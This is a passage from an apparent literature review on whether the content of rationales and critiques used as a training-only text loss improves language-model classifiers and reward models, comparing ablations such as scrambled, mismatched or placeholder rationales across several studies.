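| PaLM's rationale and the label in one sequence | 88.9% | 43.5% | 61.4% | 63.0% |

Rationales written by the smaller model recover 65% of the gain on e-SNLI, 76% on ANLI, 96% on CQA and 13% on SVAMP. This suggests that text quality matters on some tasks, but the gains on e-SNLI and CQA are only about one point. Hsieh and colleagues vary the model that writes the rationales and the arrangement of the targets, but they don't test shuffled or irrelevant text. Their results show that a training-only text loss can help a pretrained model, but not why it helps.

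Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, looked for the reason. (CoT stands for chain of thought, or written step-by-step reasoning.) They gave Mistral-7B-Instruct questions with their correct answers and had it write rationales. They then fine-tuned three small models, GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, on three sets of multiple-choice questions. A model trained to write the answer before the rationale can stop after the answer, so the rationale is used only in training.

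Averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, accuracy was 64.9% with labels only, 69.9% with the rationale before the answer and 73.2% with the rationale after it. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder would pitch a baseball faster, for example, the rationale includes bodybuilders' greater strength. Wadhwa and colleagues then scrambled the words of the rationales. Accuracy fell from 73.2% to 72.0% when the rationale came after the answer, but from 69.9% to 32.7% when it came before, because the model then had to base its answer on the jumbled text.

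A scrambled rationale still contains "strength", "throw" and "faster", and it is still paired with the right question. To predict those words, the backbone has to connect the question with the facts that answer it. The test therefore shows that coherent reasoning isn't needed, but not that the content is irrelevant. Two other controls support this. Keeping only the 15 words with the most influence on the answer, according to a gradient-based measure, gave 74.2%. Replacing the rationale with the 15 words closest in meaning to the answer gave 64.8%, which is no better than training on labels alone. The words helped only when they connected the question to the answer.

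Part of the gain from rationales may not depend on their content. GPT-2 also improved when a few meaningless placeholder tokens preceded each answer, although never by as much as with rationales. The placeholders may have helped by allowing extra computation before the answer, which a training-only rationale doesn't provide.

### A classifier built like JRM

*Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to JRM. It trains language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on seven tasks from SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark. A small classification head takes the hidden state of the last input token, while the original language-model head learns to predict the whole sequence of input, rationale written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and correct answer. Only the classification head is used at test time, so the model handles 96 to 142 times as many inputs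 per second as the same backbone does when it writes out its reasoning.

The average score rose by 1.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.1 for Qwen-3-8B, 4.2 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.6 for Qwen-3-4B. Xu and colleagues then changed the text for the two Llama models while keeping both losses at equal weight.

| Text in the second loss | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 77.3 |
| Input, matching rationale, answer | 87.5 | 81.6 |
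| Input and answer, no rationale | 86.0 | 78.4 |
| Input, rationale from another example, answer | 82.5 | 65.1 |
| Input, rationale and answer both mismatched | 45.1 | 44.6 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from rationales that match the input and the label, not from general regularization by language. The third row is the best evidence for this, because predicting the input is similar to GRM's task of predicting the response. Predicting the input recovers none of the gain for the larger model and 26% for the smaller one.

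The results on individual tasks weaken that conclusion. More than half of the smaller model's gain comes from COPA, a test of cause and effect, where its score rose from 72.2 to 89.2. The text loss raised it to 91.4 without rationales, so the largest gain in the comparison didn't depend on them. For the larger model, about 70% of the deficit in the third row comes from MultiRC, a reading task. Xu and colleagues ran each setting only once, so a gain of about one point could easily change with another run.

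The mismatched rationales did as much damage as JRM's shuffled critiques, and the possible reasons are the same. The bottom row is harder to interpret because several of its scores are no better than guessing. We would expect this if the classification head had also trained on the mismatched answers, in which case we could learn nothing about the text from the result.

### The controls side by side

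The table gives each control's share of gain where the published scores allow it.

| Study | Change to the training text | Result | What it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues, ShapeWorld | Words scrambled within each description | Little change | Content, not word order |
| Mu and colleagues, ShapeWorld | Descriptions from other tasks | Lower accuracy | Content |
| Mu and colleagues, Birds | Words scrambled within each description | Lower accuracy | Content and word order |
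| Mu and colleagues, Birds | Descriptions from other tasks | No gain and no harm | Content |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Explanations that ignore the agent's behavior | Slower learning, or none in harder tasks | Content |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Explanations from any room | No gain | Content |
| Hsieh and colleagues | Rationales from a smaller model | 13% to 96% | Unclear |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Words scrambled, after the answer | 86% | Content, not word order |
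| Wadhwa and colleagues | Only the 15 most influential words | 112% | Content |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | 15 words similar to the answer | 0% | Content |
| Xu and colleagues, 8B | Input and answer, no rationale | −24% | Content |
| Xu and colleagues, 3B | Input and answer, no rationale | 26% | Mostly content |
| Xu and colleagues, both sizes | Rationales from other examples | About −300% | Content, or harm from false text |

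Researchers use the word "shuffled" for two changes to explanations. Scrambling the words inside an explanation usually does little harm, because the words still belong to the right example. Moving whole explanations to other examples removes the gain, and for pretrained models it lowers accuracy far below the baseline.

Most of these controls suggest that the content of the explanations matters, whereas in GRM unrelated text recovered most of the gain. The difference may come partly from the networks tested. The image classifiers and agents had no pretrained features for training to damage. The language models did, but none of their controls trained them on unrelated ordinary text, as GRM's did. A list of 15 loosely related words isn't fluent enough to substitute for ordinary text.

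### Later work on when rationales help

Wadhwa and colleagues' finding that a rationale after the answer reliably helps has not held up on other tasks. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) built a collection of about 250,000 rationales for Chinese language-understanding tasks, such as classifying topics. Their smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, averaged 73.4 when trained on labels only and 68.1 when trained with a rationale after each label.

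Shi and colleagues attribute much of the problem to how training averages the loss. If a label has one token and its rationale has 100, an average over all 101 tokens gives the label about 1% of the weight. They instead averaged the label loss and the rationale loss separately and added them, which is Hsieh and colleagues' formula with λ = 1. This raised the score to 77.0. JRM also keeps its two losses separate, so it largely avoids this dilution, but the result also suggests that a poorly weighted text loss can hide a real benefit.

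*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) reports that adding rationales to fine-tuning helps on some tasks and hurts on others, and that training on many tasks at once doesn't change which ones benefit. The quality of the model that writes the rationales may also matter less than Hsieh and colleagues' results suggest, since *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that stronger teachers don't always produce better students.

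*Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (2026) also supports the training effect. It tracks agents that learn to write reasoning before they act. At intervals during training, it compares the actions they choose after reasoning with the actions they choose directly from the prompt. Both became more accurate in parallel, so learning to reason in text also improved the actions they chose directly. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning text, because the training examples also contained the correct actions.

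Two studies seem to suggest that the content of reasoning hardly matters, but they provide little evidence about JRM's design. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) finds that models fine-tuned on incorrect reasoning gave final answers at least as accurate as those of models fine-tuned on correct reasoning. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), deleting or reordering whole reasoning steps did far more damage than changing their content. The models in both studies write their reasoning before they answer, so the text works partly as a format for computation at test time. A model that generates text only during training never uses that format.

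### Implicit chain-of-thought distillation

In implicit chain-of-thought distillation, a student model learns from written reasoning but replaces the words with a short series of hidden vectors when it answers. A teacher model reads or writes the full reasoning, and training pushes the student's internal states towards the teacher's.

*KaVa* (2025) uses the same model as teacher and student, and trains the student's attention keys and values for earlier tokens to match the teacher's. *SIM-CoT* (2025) is closer to a critique loss, because it trains an auxiliary decoder to write out each reasoning step from the corresponding latent vector. The gradient of that text loss passes through the vector into the main network.

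*LoRi* (Solgi, Tian and Zhang, 2026) matches the average and spread of the teacher's hidden states within a small number of directions. In the paper's tests on three sets of maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 34.9% accuracy when trained to answer without reasoning, 53.3% with SIM-CoT, 62.9% with LoRi and 64.0% when it wrote its reasoning out. LoRi therefore kept most of the benefit of written reasoning without writing it out.

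These gains combine a training effect with extra computation, because the student still performs latent steps before each answer, which a scalar reward model does not. Testing a student that learns from the same reasoning but answers immediately would isolate the training effect. Maths is also the most favorable case. Solgi and colleagues found that training on written reasoning gave little or no advantage over ordinary fine-tuning in coding, science and commonsense questions, although Wadhwa and colleagues measured their gains on commonsense questions.

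In some of these systems, the text loss serves only to preserve an ability the model already has. *LPG* (2026) trains a safety classifier that gives its verdict after latent reasoning. It includes a loss on the teacher's full written reasoning, which the paper describes as a regularizer that stops the model from forgetting how to reason explicitly. Ankner and colleagues gave nearly the same reason for the text loss in CLoud.

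### Why the results may not carry over to reward models

Many of these networks were small or started with low accuracy, which left more room for improvement. The agents in the three-dimensional room performed close to chance without explanations, and the SuperGLUE classifier with the lowest baseline gained the most. Reward models usually start from strong pretrained backbones, so a text loss may have fewer missing features to add and more existing ones to preserve. The content of the text could therefore matter less for reward models than in these studies.

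The labels also differ. A question about a bodybuilder and a nerd has one correct answer, and a rationale can supply the fact that settles it. A preference can rest on several reasons at once, so a critique may mention a real flaw that didn't influence the choice. Predicting that flaw would teach the backbone to represent something the scalar head doesn't need. But a preference label carries less information than a correct answer, so a good critique has more to add.

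Many of the explanations also reveal the answer. Wadhwa and colleagues' sample rationale begins "The answer is B because", Xu and colleagues' text ends with the label, and a reward explanation states whether the agent chose correctly. Part of the text loss therefore repeats the label loss. This repetition might help by itself, and the COPA result suggests that it sometimes does. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* also measures how rationales written with the diagnosis known contaminate what a smaller model later writes. Filtering removed most of the contamination but brought only a limited net gain. JRM's main critiques have the same weakness, since GPT-5 wrote them to justify a known grade.

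Most of these studies measure accuracy on held-out examples, and none trains a policy against the resulting network. Lampinen and colleagues' test with separated features comes closest to measuring over-optimization, because it shows what a network relies on when a familiar shortcut stops working.
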